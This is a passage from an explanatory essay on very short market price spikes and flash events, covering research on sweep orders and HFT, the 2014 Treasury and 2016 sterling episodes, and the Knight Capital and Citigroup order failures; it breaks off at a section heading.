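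The count misses some violent moves because one trade a cent higher can split a large fall into two runs. The requirement that the price change by more than 0.8 per cent adds little for shares below $12.50, since ten one-cent falls already exceed that threshold. Johnson and colleagues illustrate two examples. Shares in Ambac, a bond insurer, were trading below $2 when they fell 22 cents, or 14 per cent, in 25 milliseconds on 4 November 2009. Shares in Super Micro Computer rose $2.75, or 26 per cent, also in 25 milliseconds.

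### The one-second boundary

Very short events were the most common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000. Over longer periods, the sizes of price changes tend to follow a power law, which means that each doubling in size cuts the number of changes by the same factor. Johnson and colleagues found that price changes in events longer than a second fitted this pattern well. When they included shorter events, the fit broke down, at around 950 milliseconds for rises and 650 for falls.

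They linked these figures to human reaction times. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need at least about a second to notice a cue and physically react. They suggested that falls might have the lower threshold because most traders own shares and so react to a fall as fast as they can.

The match with human reaction time is suggestive, but reaction times vary so much with the person and the task that some figure between half a second and a second was always likely to fit. Few events also lasted longer than a second, and with so little data, a test will rarely reject a power law even if it is wrong. However, Johnson and colleagues reported that other statistical measures showed the same change.

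### Many programs, few strategies

To explain the change, they used a model of N traders who repeatedly compete by buying or selling. All of them see the same information, which is whether the price rose or fell at each of the last m steps. Each trader has a few strategies, which are rules for what to do after each possible history, and uses whichever has worked best recently. A trader with no successful strategy sits out. The model contains 2^(m+1) different strategies, so the number of strategies per trader is

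η = 2^(m+1) / N

If 1,000 traders remember 12 steps, they have 8,192 strategies between them, or about eight per trader (η ≈ 8), and few traders use the same one. Their trades mostly cancel out, and Johnson and colleagues' formula gives a typical price swing of about 30 in the model's units. If the same traders remember only three steps, there are 16 strategies, with more than 60 traders for each. Large groups then buy or sell together without meaning to, and the typical swing rises to between 144 and 204. Swings grow in proportion to the number of traders, N, in this crowded state, but only with the square root of N in the uncrowded state.

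Johnson and colleagues argued that a program must be simple to act within milliseconds, so fast programs have short memories and few strategies, and tend to crowd into the same ones. A crash caused this way would be a clear case of emergent behaviour, since anyone could read each rule and none of them refers to a crash. But the model shows only that crowding could produce such events. The researchers did not know who had made the trades or what strategies the programs used, and they accepted that choosing between explanations might require data on the identity of trades.

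### One order that looks like many

A single large sell order can produce a run of ten falling prices that looks like the work of many sellers, because the exchange can report a separate trade at each price the order reaches as it moves down the order book.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 events from September to November 2008 and May 2010. The average event lasted 413 milliseconds and consisted of 19 trades, and about 87 per cent of the trades were marked as part of an intermarket sweep order.

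Sweep orders exist because of a US rule that protects the best price displayed on each exchange, but not the orders waiting behind it. An exchange generally may not fill an order at a worse price while another displays a better one. The sender of a sweep order takes over this duty by simultaneously sending orders to the other exchanges to take their best prices. The exchange that receives the main order can then fill it immediately without checking the others.

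Suppose somebody wants to sell 5,000 shares. Exchange A has a buyer for 200 at $40.00 and very few orders between there and $39.60. Exchange B has buyers for 300 at $40.00 and for another 4,500 at $39.99. The rule allows the seller to send 300 shares to B and 4,700 to A. The first 200 at A sell for $40.00 and the other 4,500 sell at lower and lower prices, down to $39.60. The price at A falls by 1 per cent while buyers at B are still offering $39.99 for 4,500 shares.

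Golub and colleagues attributed 68 per cent of the events to sweep orders and 5 per cent to exchanges' routing software, which can have the same effect. They left the rest unclassified. In one of the sweeps, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell $1.89, or 1.6 per cent, in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. The fall consisted of 58 trades, all but the first marked as sweeps.

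Johnson and colleagues argued that a faulty rule about crashes was not the whole explanation, because price rises were as common as falls. The rule on displayed prices weakens this argument because it applies to buyers as well as sellers and so would produce both.

Golub and colleagues suspected that HFT firms sent the sweep orders, because ordinary investors cannot send them directly. But brokers can send them, including on behalf of clients such as pension funds. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, studied extreme price moves in the shares of large and medium-sized companies between January 2014 and June 2015. Hybrid firms appeared to drive the moves. These firms trade mainly for clients but may use technology similar to that of HFT firms.

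### Large orders or empty order books

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, also favoured the single-order explanation. They found 5,529 events in the shares of S&P 500 companies in 2007 and 2008, and measured the largest single jump in the best resting price during each. In 57 per cent of falls and 60 per cent of rises, one jump moved the price by at least 0.5 per cent. They concluded that large orders were the main cause, and that a human trader could therefore set off an event as easily as a program.

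Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, so they called for someone to repeat the work with millisecond data. The best price can also jump without a large order. If the buyers at the top of the order book cancel their orders, the best price drops without anyone selling a share.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used better data to revisit the earlier results. They studied 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014, with times recorded to the millisecond, and 100 in 2021, with times recorded to the nanosecond. Using the 1.5-second limit, they found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Single jumps of more than half a per cent remained common, appearing in between 40 and 62 per cent of events across all the years compared.

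They then added up the shares traded from the start of each event until the price had moved 0.8 per cent. The biggest jumps tended to involve fewer shares. Braun and colleagues call an order "large" if it moves the price a lot, but many of these orders seem not to have been for an unusual number of shares. On average, the spread between the best buying and selling prices was already widening before the run of trades began. Most events came shortly after the main session opened at 9:30 a.m. or closed at 4 p.m., when order books are filling up or emptying. Henrichs and colleagues think the most likely mechanism is that traders cancel resting orders, which leaves gaps in the order book, and an incoming order then moves the price across one.

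This would also explain why some shares had many more events than others. Braun and colleagues found many empty price levels in the order book of Goldman Sachs, which had 124 events in 2008, and few in that of Apple, which had nine. Johnson and colleagues noticed that the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and compared the events to the tiny cracks that can precede the failure of an aircraft fuselage. Thin order books in a banking crisis are a simpler explanation, and events in Braun and colleagues' data increased most steeply in September and October 2008, when the crisis was already under way.

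The 2021 figures need some care because 492 events fell on 28 January alone, 444 of them in American Airlines during a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet against a share rush to buy it back. Henrichs and colleagues also go too far in saying that interactions involving HFT programs do not appear to be responsible, since their data don't identify traders. They argue from the similarity between years with different amounts of HFT, but on the estimates they cite, its share of US trading was at least about a quarter throughout 2006 to 2018, so they had no year without fast programs for comparison.

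### Who trades during the move

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) used data that distinguished HFT firms from other traders. It divided the day into ten-second intervals and studied the most extreme 0.1 per cent of price changes. On average, HFT firms supplied liquidity during these moves by buying what others were selling, or selling what others were buying, and there was little evidence that they caused the moves. But when several shares made extreme moves at once, HFT firms took more liquidity than they supplied.

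*Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*, a thesis by Sokolov (2017), describes two opposing incentives. A trader who expects the price to bounce back has a reason to keep buying as it falls, while limited capital and the fear of trading against someone better informed are reasons to stop. Sokolov found that the first incentive is usually stronger. This could plausibly reverse when many shares fall together, because the losses would arrive together and bad news becomes a more likely explanation.

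Simultaneous events are not especially rare. Braun and colleagues found more than one event in 9 per cent of the seconds that contained any. At 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008 there were eight, all price falls, in the shares of six energy companies. A single order for one company's shares could not have caused all eight, but a program selling a whole group of shares could have, as could several programs reacting to the same change in the oil price. The single-order explanation therefore still allows for some of the interaction that Johnson had in mind.

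Brogaard and colleagues' main result also depends on their use of ten-second intervals, which are more than 20 times as long as the average event in Golub and colleagues' sample. An HFT firm could sell 5,000 shares during a half-second fall, buy 8,000 in the rest of the interval, and be counted as supplying liquidity. Brogaard and colleagues also looked at the intervals second by second, but a half-second fall and the start of the rebound can fit into one second.

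Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, defined each event as a sequence of price moves with an exact beginning and end, rather than using fixed intervals. They found no evidence that HFT firms triggered the events, but the firms worsened them by adding to the pressure in the direction of the move. *High-frequency trading during flash crashes* (2020) reports that HFT firms consumed liquidity in crashes even when the exchange was rewarding them for supplying it, while slower traders bought at the reduced price. These findings resemble those of Kirilenko and colleagues for 2010, when HFT firms sold just ahead of falling prices. The evidence that HFT firms don't usually start these events is fairly consistent. Whether they dampen or worsen them probably depends on how long after the first trade their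 activity is measured.

### Lasting harm and limits set in advance

Whatever causes these events, Johnson and colleagues were right about the limits of human intervention. The average event in Golub and colleagues' sample would be over before a chess grandmaster could recognise checkmate. In the longest events, a person might have half a second left after reacting, but would have to decide whether the price reflected real news before doing anything about it. The prices on screen might also be out of date. In 38 per cent of the events, the public price feed still showed the best orders after traders had cancelled them.

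The price often recovers without intervention. Researchers measure this with a recovery ratio, the share of the move that later trades have reversed. In the first run in the table, a later trade at $39.93 would recover 28 of the 35 cents, a ratio of 0.8. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of events had almost fully recovered after a single trade, but about 30 per cent had recovered less than a fifth of the move even after 30 or more trades. Henrichs and colleagues found that the outcome is largely settled within 50 to 100 trades. A price that stays down isn't necessarily wrong, since it may already have been moving toward that level.

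Trades made during a spike stand even when the price recovers. In the Goldman Sachs event, 86,000 shares changed hands at up to $1.89 below the starting price, so the sellers received at most about $163,000 less than they would have at that price, and the buyers gained the same amount. Whoever sent the sweep order had chosen the lowest price they would accept, so an investor whose stop order was triggered by the fall would have a better claim to be a victim. Trading also becomes more expensive for everyone else. In the minute after an event, the gap between the best prices to buy and to sell averaged 0.58 per cent, up from 0.24 per cent in the minute before. This raises the cost of buying and immediately reselling $10,000 of shares from $24 to $58.

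Some spikes do much more damage. On 23 March 2012 BATS, then the third-largest US electronic exchange, began selling its own shares to the public. Golub and colleagues report that a series of sweep orders on a rival exchange took the price from $15.25 to a fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds. BATS withdrew the shares from trading later that day.

People can protect themselves against such events only by setting limits beforehand. An investor can name the lowest acceptable price when selling, a firm can cap the size of an order according to how many shares buyers want at nearby prices, and an exchange can impose price bands, which block trades too far from a recent price. These limits work without anyone understanding the event as it happens, but only if they are set sensibly. Sweep orders already carry a price limit, but those in Golub and colleagues' sample still went far down the order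 book because their senders had set the limit so loosely.

Changing the rules is harder. Golub and colleagues considered extending protection to every resting order on every exchange, but thought this would be very costly and that many of those orders would disappear before anyone could trade against them. They suggested that regulators consider banning sweep orders instead. Johnson and colleagues proposed adding programs whose strategies oppose the most popular ones, which greatly reduces price swings in their model. In a real market, someone would first have to identify the popular strategies, which firms keep secret.

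## Treasury bonds in 2014 and sterling in 2016: no single cause found

Most researchers who studied very short price spikes could not tell who had traded. The investigators of two larger events, in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 and in the pound on 7 October 2016, had more information. Both groups concluded that several conditions had contributed to the price moves, but neither could establish what triggered the moves.

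### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

The US government borrows by selling bonds called Treasuries, which investors trade with each other. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at the current price and keeps it until the government repays it, so the yield falls when the price rises. Banks and trading firms trade the newest Treasuries in the cash market, on electronic platforms with order books. Treasury futures trade in Chicago, and trading programs keep cash and futures prices closely in line.

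At 8:30 a.m. on 15 October, figures showed that US retail sales excluding cars had fallen by 0.2 per cent in September, when economists had expected a rise of 0.2 per cent. Based on the previous two years, a surprise of that size should have lowered the ten-year yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but the yield fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes. Many funds had borrowed to bet on rising interest rates and had been closing those bets at a loss for two weeks. Closing such a bet means buying, which pushes yields down further.

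Order books thinned over the next hour. Then the ten-year yield fell from 2.02 per cent at 9:33:19 to 1.86 per cent at 9:39:39, and by 9:44:35 it was back at 1.99 per cent. The fall meant a price rise of about 1.4 per cent, which is modest for a share but very large for a Treasury when there is no news. Over the whole day the yield ranged over 0.37 percentage points. It had exceeded that range on only three days since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement.

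The main account is the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), written with the Federal Reserve and the two regulators that investigated the 2010 crash. The staff had order and trade records from two cash platforms and the futures exchange, which identified the firms and were accurate to the millisecond. They compared 15 October with 16 other days, four of them volatile.

Between 9:30 and 9:45, resting orders for the ten-year bond were about a fifth of their usual amount, while trading volume reached six to ten times its average. Yet trading never stopped, prices moved without large gaps, and the platforms cancelled no trades.

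More than half of the trading came from principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely by computer program. The staff avoided the term HFT because they found it hard to distinguish HFT firms from others. The table gives shares of trading in the ten-year bond and its futures contract.

| Group and market | Whole day | Price rising, 9:33–9:39 | Price falling, 9:39–9:45 |
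|---|---|---|---|
| Principal trading firms, cash | 54.8% | 73.5% | 62.3% |
| Principal trading firms, futures | 59.4% | 68.4% | 56.6% |
| Banks' dealers, cash | 35.7% | 21.4% | 33.6% |
| Banks' dealers, futures | 17.6% | 14.1% | 24.5% |

The two groups protected themselves in different ways, both of which left less for buyers to buy. Principal trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered to trade much smaller amounts. Bank dealers moved their prices further apart and, for brief periods, offered few or no bonds for sale in the cash market.

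Some of the trading firms' programs sold to eager buyers as the price rose, while others were eager buyers themselves. The staff checked each program to see whether this buying was hedging, since a market maker that keeps selling may buy back some bonds to limit its risk. They found that most of the buying added to the firms' existing positions. So a substantial group of programs was trading in the direction of the price, even though the firms' combined holdings barely changed.

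### Firms on both sides of the same trade

The staff also found a lot of self-trading, in which the same firm is both buyer and seller. This can happen by accident when a firm runs one program that posts offers to sell bonds and another that buys when it predicts a price rise, and the second accepts an offer from the first. The firm's holdings don't change, but other traders see a purchase, which looks like demand. Trading platforms provide a setting that blocks such matches, but many firms were free to leave it off. Self-trading can be illegal if a firm does it to mislead others, but the staff made no finding on whether any firm had done so.

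On the ordinary comparison days, self-trading made up 5.6 per cent of cash trading in the ten-year bond and 2.7 per cent of futures trading. While the price was rising sharply on 15 October, the figures were 14.9 and 11.5 per cent. The buying program initiated most of these trades. In the cash market, self-trades accounted for about $160 million, or nearly a fifth, of the amount by which buyer-initiated trades exceeded seller-initiated ones, so that part of the apparent buying pressure changed nobody's holdings.

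The staff did not know whether self-trading contributed to the price move. The price fell almost as fast as it had risen, even though self-trading made up only 1.2 per cent of cash trading during the fall, so the market could move at that speed without much of it. Self-trading may still have made the rise larger by misleading other firms' programs.

### What the records ruled out

The staff found no exceptionally large order, which would have been the simplest explanation. The closest were two orders to buy futures at any price, one for $300 million of bonds at 9:33:45 and one for $210 million at 9:34:07. Neither moved the price much by itself, and orders of that size generally had little effect on the comparison days. The same order could have had more effect on 15 October, however, because the order book was unusually thin.

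The staff also found few stop orders. No group's net holdings changed much during the 12 minutes, so traders closing bets on higher rates might explain the morning's fall in yields but not the sudden move and its reversal.

Other evidence was harder to interpret. At around 9:34, a few firms that hardly traded that day cancelled a very large number of futures orders far from the current price. Messages reached the exchange at about 40 per millisecond, and its software slowed down. Traders could see only the ten best prices on each side of the book, so they could not see these cancellations. But some programs monitor the exchange's delays and trade differently when the delays increase.

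The rally reversed at about 9:39, as the price of 30-year bond futures rose far enough to bring some large sell orders within the ten-price display limit. The orders were already in the book, and most of them never traded. If programs reacted when those orders became visible, the rally ended partly because of a rule about what the exchange displays. The cash platforms had no circuit breakers to stop the rally, and the exchange did not halt Treasury futures.

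The staff had no data on dealers' trades with their customers or on interest-rate options, so they could not test some traders' suspicion that dealers had been buying to hedge options.

### Sterling just after midnight

The event of 7 October 2016 took place in the spot market, where people exchange currencies straight away. The main account is *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), by a committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The times below are in British Summer Time.

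| Time | Price of a pound | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | $1.2600 | Heavy selling begins |
| 00:07:11 | $1.2494 | £252 million has traded against the dollar on the Thomson Reuters platform in eight seconds |
| 00:07:15 | $1.24 | CME pauses sterling futures for ten seconds |
| 00:07:34 | $1.20 | Buy orders have run out on several platforms |
| 00:07:41 | $1.1491 | Lowest trade on the Thomson Reuters platform |
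| About 00:20 | 2.2% below the start | Prices settle |

The first one per cent or so of the fall was orderly, and the gap between buying and selling prices hardly changed until 00:07:14. Prices then began to jump from one trade to the next.

The timing mattered because London and New York had finished for the day and China was on holiday. Bank of England staff estimated that when the price range within a minute widened by a tenth of a cent, the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 0.003 cents in the daytime and by 0.02 cents at night. These estimates come from four days of data and have wide margins of error. They also account for only the first minute, after which the gap grew much wider than even the night-time estimate predicted, so a quiet hour alone doesn't explain what happened.

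Banks' options hedging probably added a great deal to the selling. Suppose a bank has sold clients the right to sell it £100 million at $1.24 a pound. If the pound falls well below $1.24, the clients will use that right and the bank will lose money. The bank hedges by selling pounds in advance, perhaps a total of £30 million when the price is $1.26, £50 million at $1.24 and nearly £100 million at $1.18. It therefore sells more as the price falls, which creates a feedback loop if many banks hold similar options. Some options also switch on or off at a set price, so the bank may have to trade a large amount at once.

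Using data from 12 banks, the BIS estimated that a fall of this size could have required up to £3.5 billion of selling, mostly to hedge options and partly to carry out clients' stop orders. Trading on the two venues it studied came to just over £2 billion in ten minutes. The need to sell was greatest around $1.24, where the disorder began. Little further selling was required near the lowest prices, which may be why the fall ended there. These are estimates of how much the banks needed to sell, and they probably sold less.

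### When the futures price stopped

Some market makers' programs check their spot prices against the CME futures price and hedge with futures. When CME paused futures trading at 00:07:15, those programs could do neither, while the spot market stayed open. Fourteen seconds later, futures reached the lowest price that CME allowed that day, about $1.22, and could not trade lower for two minutes, even as the spot price fell below $1.15. A program that compared the two prices would have found a large discrepancy and might have stopped quoting.

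In 2010, the market recovered just after a pause in trading of one futures contract. In 2016, a pause may have made things worse, but the BIS could not separate its effect from that of the price fall that triggered it, and spot trading was already becoming disorderly.

Firms that stopped quoting stayed out for two to 30 minutes, and many needed a manager's approval to restart. The staff on duty at that hour often had less experience trading sterling and were allowed to take less risk. Some traders also worried that dealing at such strange prices might later look like misconduct. Many firms told the BIS they were content to have stayed out, although they could have made money by buying at the bottom.

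### Triggers that nobody could confirm

The selling began ten seconds before the *Financial Times* published the article that early commentators blamed for the fall. The article, which appeared at 00:07:13, covered the French president's demand for tough Brexit negotiations, and other websites had reported his remarks earlier that evening. The article cannot have started the fall, although it may have added slightly to it.

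Traders also suggested a typing error, a deliberate attempt to push the price down, and selling by private investors in Asia as causes. The BIS found little or no hard evidence for any of these. Its report did not examine the conduct of individual traders. According to "What caused October's sterling flash crash?" in *The Irish Times*, the *Financial Times* had reported that regulators were looking at the activity of a Citi trader in Japan. Citi said its trading operations had functioned appropriately in a thin market.

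Both investigations used the sequence of events to reject explanations and compared the day with calmer ones. But in the Treasury case, finding no giant order is much stronger evidence that there was none, because the staff had nearly complete records of the most active markets. The BIS had records, without traders' names, from two venues that each normally handle about 5 to 10 per cent of sterling trading. A mistaken order on another platform might not have appeared in its data.

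The BIS attributed both events to a "confluence of factors". Staff at the U.S. Department of the Treasury and the other agencies had claimed less. They thought their findings helped explain the conditions for the price move, but they did not identify what had triggered it or its reversal.

### Joint causes and an unknown cause

An event can have several joint causes even when every fact about it is known. Suppose, in another invented example, that somebody sells £250 million at night. Buyers will take £200 million at prices down to $1.24. If the price falls below $1.24, hedging programs must sell another £300 million. Buyers below that price will take £400 million if the market makers stay and £100 million if they leave. In this example, the market makers leave.

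| What is different | Sales below $1.24 | Buyers below $1.24 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £350m | £100m | Buyers run out |
| Nobody makes the first sale | 0 | £100m | No fall |
| The sale comes in the daytime, with buyers for £600m above $1.24 | 0 | £100m | Price stays above $1.24 |
| No programs need to hedge | £50m | £100m | Price falls a little further and stops |
| The market makers stay | £350m | £400m | Price falls further, but buyers remain |

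The collapse requires all four conditions, so the question of which one was the real cause has no good answer, even with more data. More data could identify who made the first sale if that were unknown, but that is a separate problem.

Whether a condition was necessary depends on what else would have happened without it, and neither investigation could rerun events to find out. For example, if stop orders would also have added £300 million of sales below $1.24, removing the hedging programs would no longer have prevented the collapse. The best evidence concerns the hour of the sterling crash. Bank of England estimates suggest that the same selling would have done less damage in the daytime. It seems plausible that a fuller order book at 9:33 would have limited the move in Treasuries, but nobody has tested this.

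The trigger for the Swiss franc's sudden rise in 2015 was known, whereas investigators know more about what amplified sterling's fall in 2016 than about what triggered it. On 15 January 2015 Switzerland's central bank stopped holding down the franc's value against the euro. The franc rose by about 41 per cent in 20 minutes, then lost more than 60 per cent of that gain in the next 20. The central bank's decision did not explain why the franc rose so far above the level it soon returned to. Part of the explanation was that automated market makers had withdrawn.

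The BIS also listed earlier currency moves under similar conditions. In January 2016 the South African rand fell by about 8 per cent in ten minutes, again in early Asian trading, and options hedging and stop orders probably amplified the fall. This supports the idea that the combination is dangerous, but the list contains only sharp moves, so it can't show how often the same conditions occur without one.

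### Later research

*Retrospective* (Harkrader and Puglia, 2020) re-examines 15 October 2014 by looking at mortgage bonds, which the joint report's data did not cover. Later researchers have tried to measure how much of sterling's fall the known selling can explain.

Noss, Pedace and colleagues (2017), in *The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, found that the first part of the fall was about as large as expected from the recorded sell orders, but the rest was much larger. Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, estimated from past movements in the exchange rate that the orders should have lowered the price by between 1.03 and 2.87 per cent. They reported that it fell by 1.8 per cent in the first 15 seconds and by around 9 per cent altogether.

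This is fairly good evidence that the first 15 seconds can be explained without a hidden force, though it doesn't show whether one seller or many placed the orders. The 2017 paper suggested that the unexplained part might support the theory that the futures pause amplified the fall. That inference is weak, because any other reason for buyers to withdraw would leave the same part unexplained. In 2018 Noss and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to know how much weight to give each explanation.

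The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) used about 30,000 trades in currency derivatives, such as options, that dealers made directly with clients and each other. Dealers' trading fell from a normal £32 million a second to £0.2 million, and trades between dealers fell from 61 to 2 per cent of the market. Dealers could then hedge only 31 per cent of their trades with clients. The FCA estimated that the resulting feedback loop reduced the spot market's liquidity by 12 per cent.

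These data show the dealers' withdrawal in more detail than the BIS could, but the comparison exaggerates it because the £32 million is a whole-day average and sterling trading always drops around midnight. If the 12 per cent estimate is right, this particular feedback loop also had a fairly small amplifying effect. In *Flash crash in an OTC market*, a peer-reviewed version of the study, Schroeder, Lepone and colleagues (2020) said only that the collapse of trading between dealers may explain the dealers' withdrawal. The FCA wrote that there was "still no precise answer" to how the crash started.

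## Knight Capital and Citigroup: two firms that lost control of their own orders

Investigators never established what triggered the Treasury and sterling moves, which involved many firms at once. A cause is easier to trace when one firm sends all the unwanted orders and regulators can examine its records. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of orders that neither it nor its customers wanted, and lost over $460 million. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares, entered $444 billion by mistake, and had sold $1.4 billion before cancelling the rest.

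### A missed server and a reused flag

Knight handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

The fault was in SMARS, a router that ran on eight servers. It received each customer's order, known as the parent order, from another part of Knight's system, then sent smaller child orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount.

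The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new program for private investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers as dormant code, which is unused but can still run if it gets the right input. For Power Peg, that input was a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. Knight's programmers reused the flag so that "yes" would start the new code instead. This was safe only if every server had the new code and none still had Power Peg.

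Power Peg no longer worked properly either. It had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order, so that the router would stop once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's code because another application needed it, and accidentally disabled it for Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

From 27 July 2012, Knight copied the new code to the eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

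### One order on two servers

The invented example below shows how an updated server and the eighth server each handle an order to buy 500 shares with the flag set to "yes".

| Event | Updated server | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrives | The new code starts | Power Peg starts |
| Child orders buy 200 shares | 300 left to buy | No working count, so still 500 to buy |
| Child orders buy 300 more | None left, so the server stops | Still 500 to buy |
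| Child orders buy 10,000 more | Does not happen | Still 500 to buy |

Another part of Knight's system did record that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

The defective code processed 212 parent orders from customers. In about 45 minutes it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. That is an average of about 19,000 trades for each parent order, and nearly 1,500 trades a second. The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so someone inspecting the child orders one at a time would probably have found nothing odd about their size.

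Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own and would have to buy back. Its trading had also moved prices against it, raising the prices of the shares it bought and lowering the prices of those it sold. In 37 of the shares, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent. The exchange cancelled trades in only six of the shares. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced) reported that Goldman Sachs had agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount.

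The day after the failure, Knight Capital (2012) put the loss at about $440 million, more than its revenue for the previous quarter, which was $289 million according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). The final figure was $461.1 million. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* attributed $457.6 million of it to the trading itself, and the rest was related costs. Customers and trading partners lost confidence in the firm, and Knight Capital later said this would have threatened its ability to continue without the $400 million that investors put in on 6 August. It merged with another trading company, GETCO, the following July.

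Knight said that the errors had not hurt its clients, but they raised trading costs for other investors. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, used the failure as a natural experiment because it was unrelated to news about the companies whose shares Knight traded. Shares that Knight bought heavily rose in price by about 4 per cent, and those it sold heavily fell by about the same amount. Prices and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell took a day to return to normal. Trading costs for large investors stayed higher for more than a week.

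### What Knight's staff could see

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m., when one of Knight's systems responded to some customers' orders for early trading by sending automatic emails to a group of staff. The emails named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards. They might have helped a programmer who remembered Power Peg and wondered why a function abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors, but someone who didn't know the history could easily have found the word "disabled" reassuring.

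Soon after trading began, senior staff could see positions building up in an account called the 33 Account, and Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that the exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening. But Knight used the account to hold several kinds of position temporarily, including trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order, so staff could not quickly tell where a large total had come from.

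Knight's main monitoring screen, PMON, showed positions after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display each account's limits, so staff had to know them already. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and its figures became inaccurate.

The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. They grew more slowly at the start, but an automatic stop at $2 million would probably still have ended the trading in its first minute or two. A separate control limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it did not apply to orders for the exchange's opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212.

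### The attempted repair

Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

The SEC concluded that removing the new code from those seven servers "worsened the problem". Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a new fault, but the technicians could have done it safely only after stopping the flagged orders or disconnecting the router.

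It is unclear how much this added to the loss. The SEC's order does not give the time of the removal or divide the loss between the eighth server and the others. The SEC wrote that the 212 orders arrived before the market opened, but also that the removal sent "additional incoming parent orders" to Power Peg. It did not say whether these were among the 212. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12 per cent above its recent average in the first minute, more than double the average in the third, and about six times the average at its peak at 9:58. This pattern would fit a removal some time in the first half-hour, but other traders reacting to the price swings could also have added to the volume.

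Outsiders had to guess at the cause. In WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?*, a former bank technologist said the program had probably failed to register its completed trades and so kept trading, which was very close to the actual cause. But WatersTechnology's *September 2012* (2012) attributed the loss to a program that had squeezed several days' orders into less than an hour. Knight told investors on 9 August that the problem was related to software installed "that day", as Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012) reported, but the SEC found that the installation had started five days before the failure. The full explanation became public more than 14 months after the failure.

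### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup's London firm to sell futures on an index of world shares. The deal would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so a trader set out to hedge part of this risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The main sources are the *Final Notice* (2024) from each of the firm's two regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority. The notices share much of their wording, so neither independently confirms the other. The firm settled both cases.

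A spreadsheet tool that could have prepared the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly. The system had one box for the dollar value of the sale and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

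The trader did check the total. The order system had a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the external price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen displayed the true value, but the trader didn't check them. An error message or an empty field would have been safer, because using −1 for the missing price produced a plausible total.

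The table shows how much of the basket survived at each stage.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| After the order system's compulsory limits | 291 | $196bn |
| After the trading system rejected seven more orders | 284 | $189bn |
| Never suspended during the selling and still available to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

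The compulsory limits, called hard blocks, stopped any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares of one company. No hard block applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket.

The automated part of the process limited the damage. The $189 billion went to an execution algorithm set to spread the sale over the rest of the day. In just under 14 minutes it sold less than 1 per cent of this amount. Automatic checks suspended 242 orders during that time. One check applied to orders in a share whose price had moved by 15 per cent since the order arrived, and it suspended only eight. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and had not reviewed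 it since.

### 711 warnings in one box

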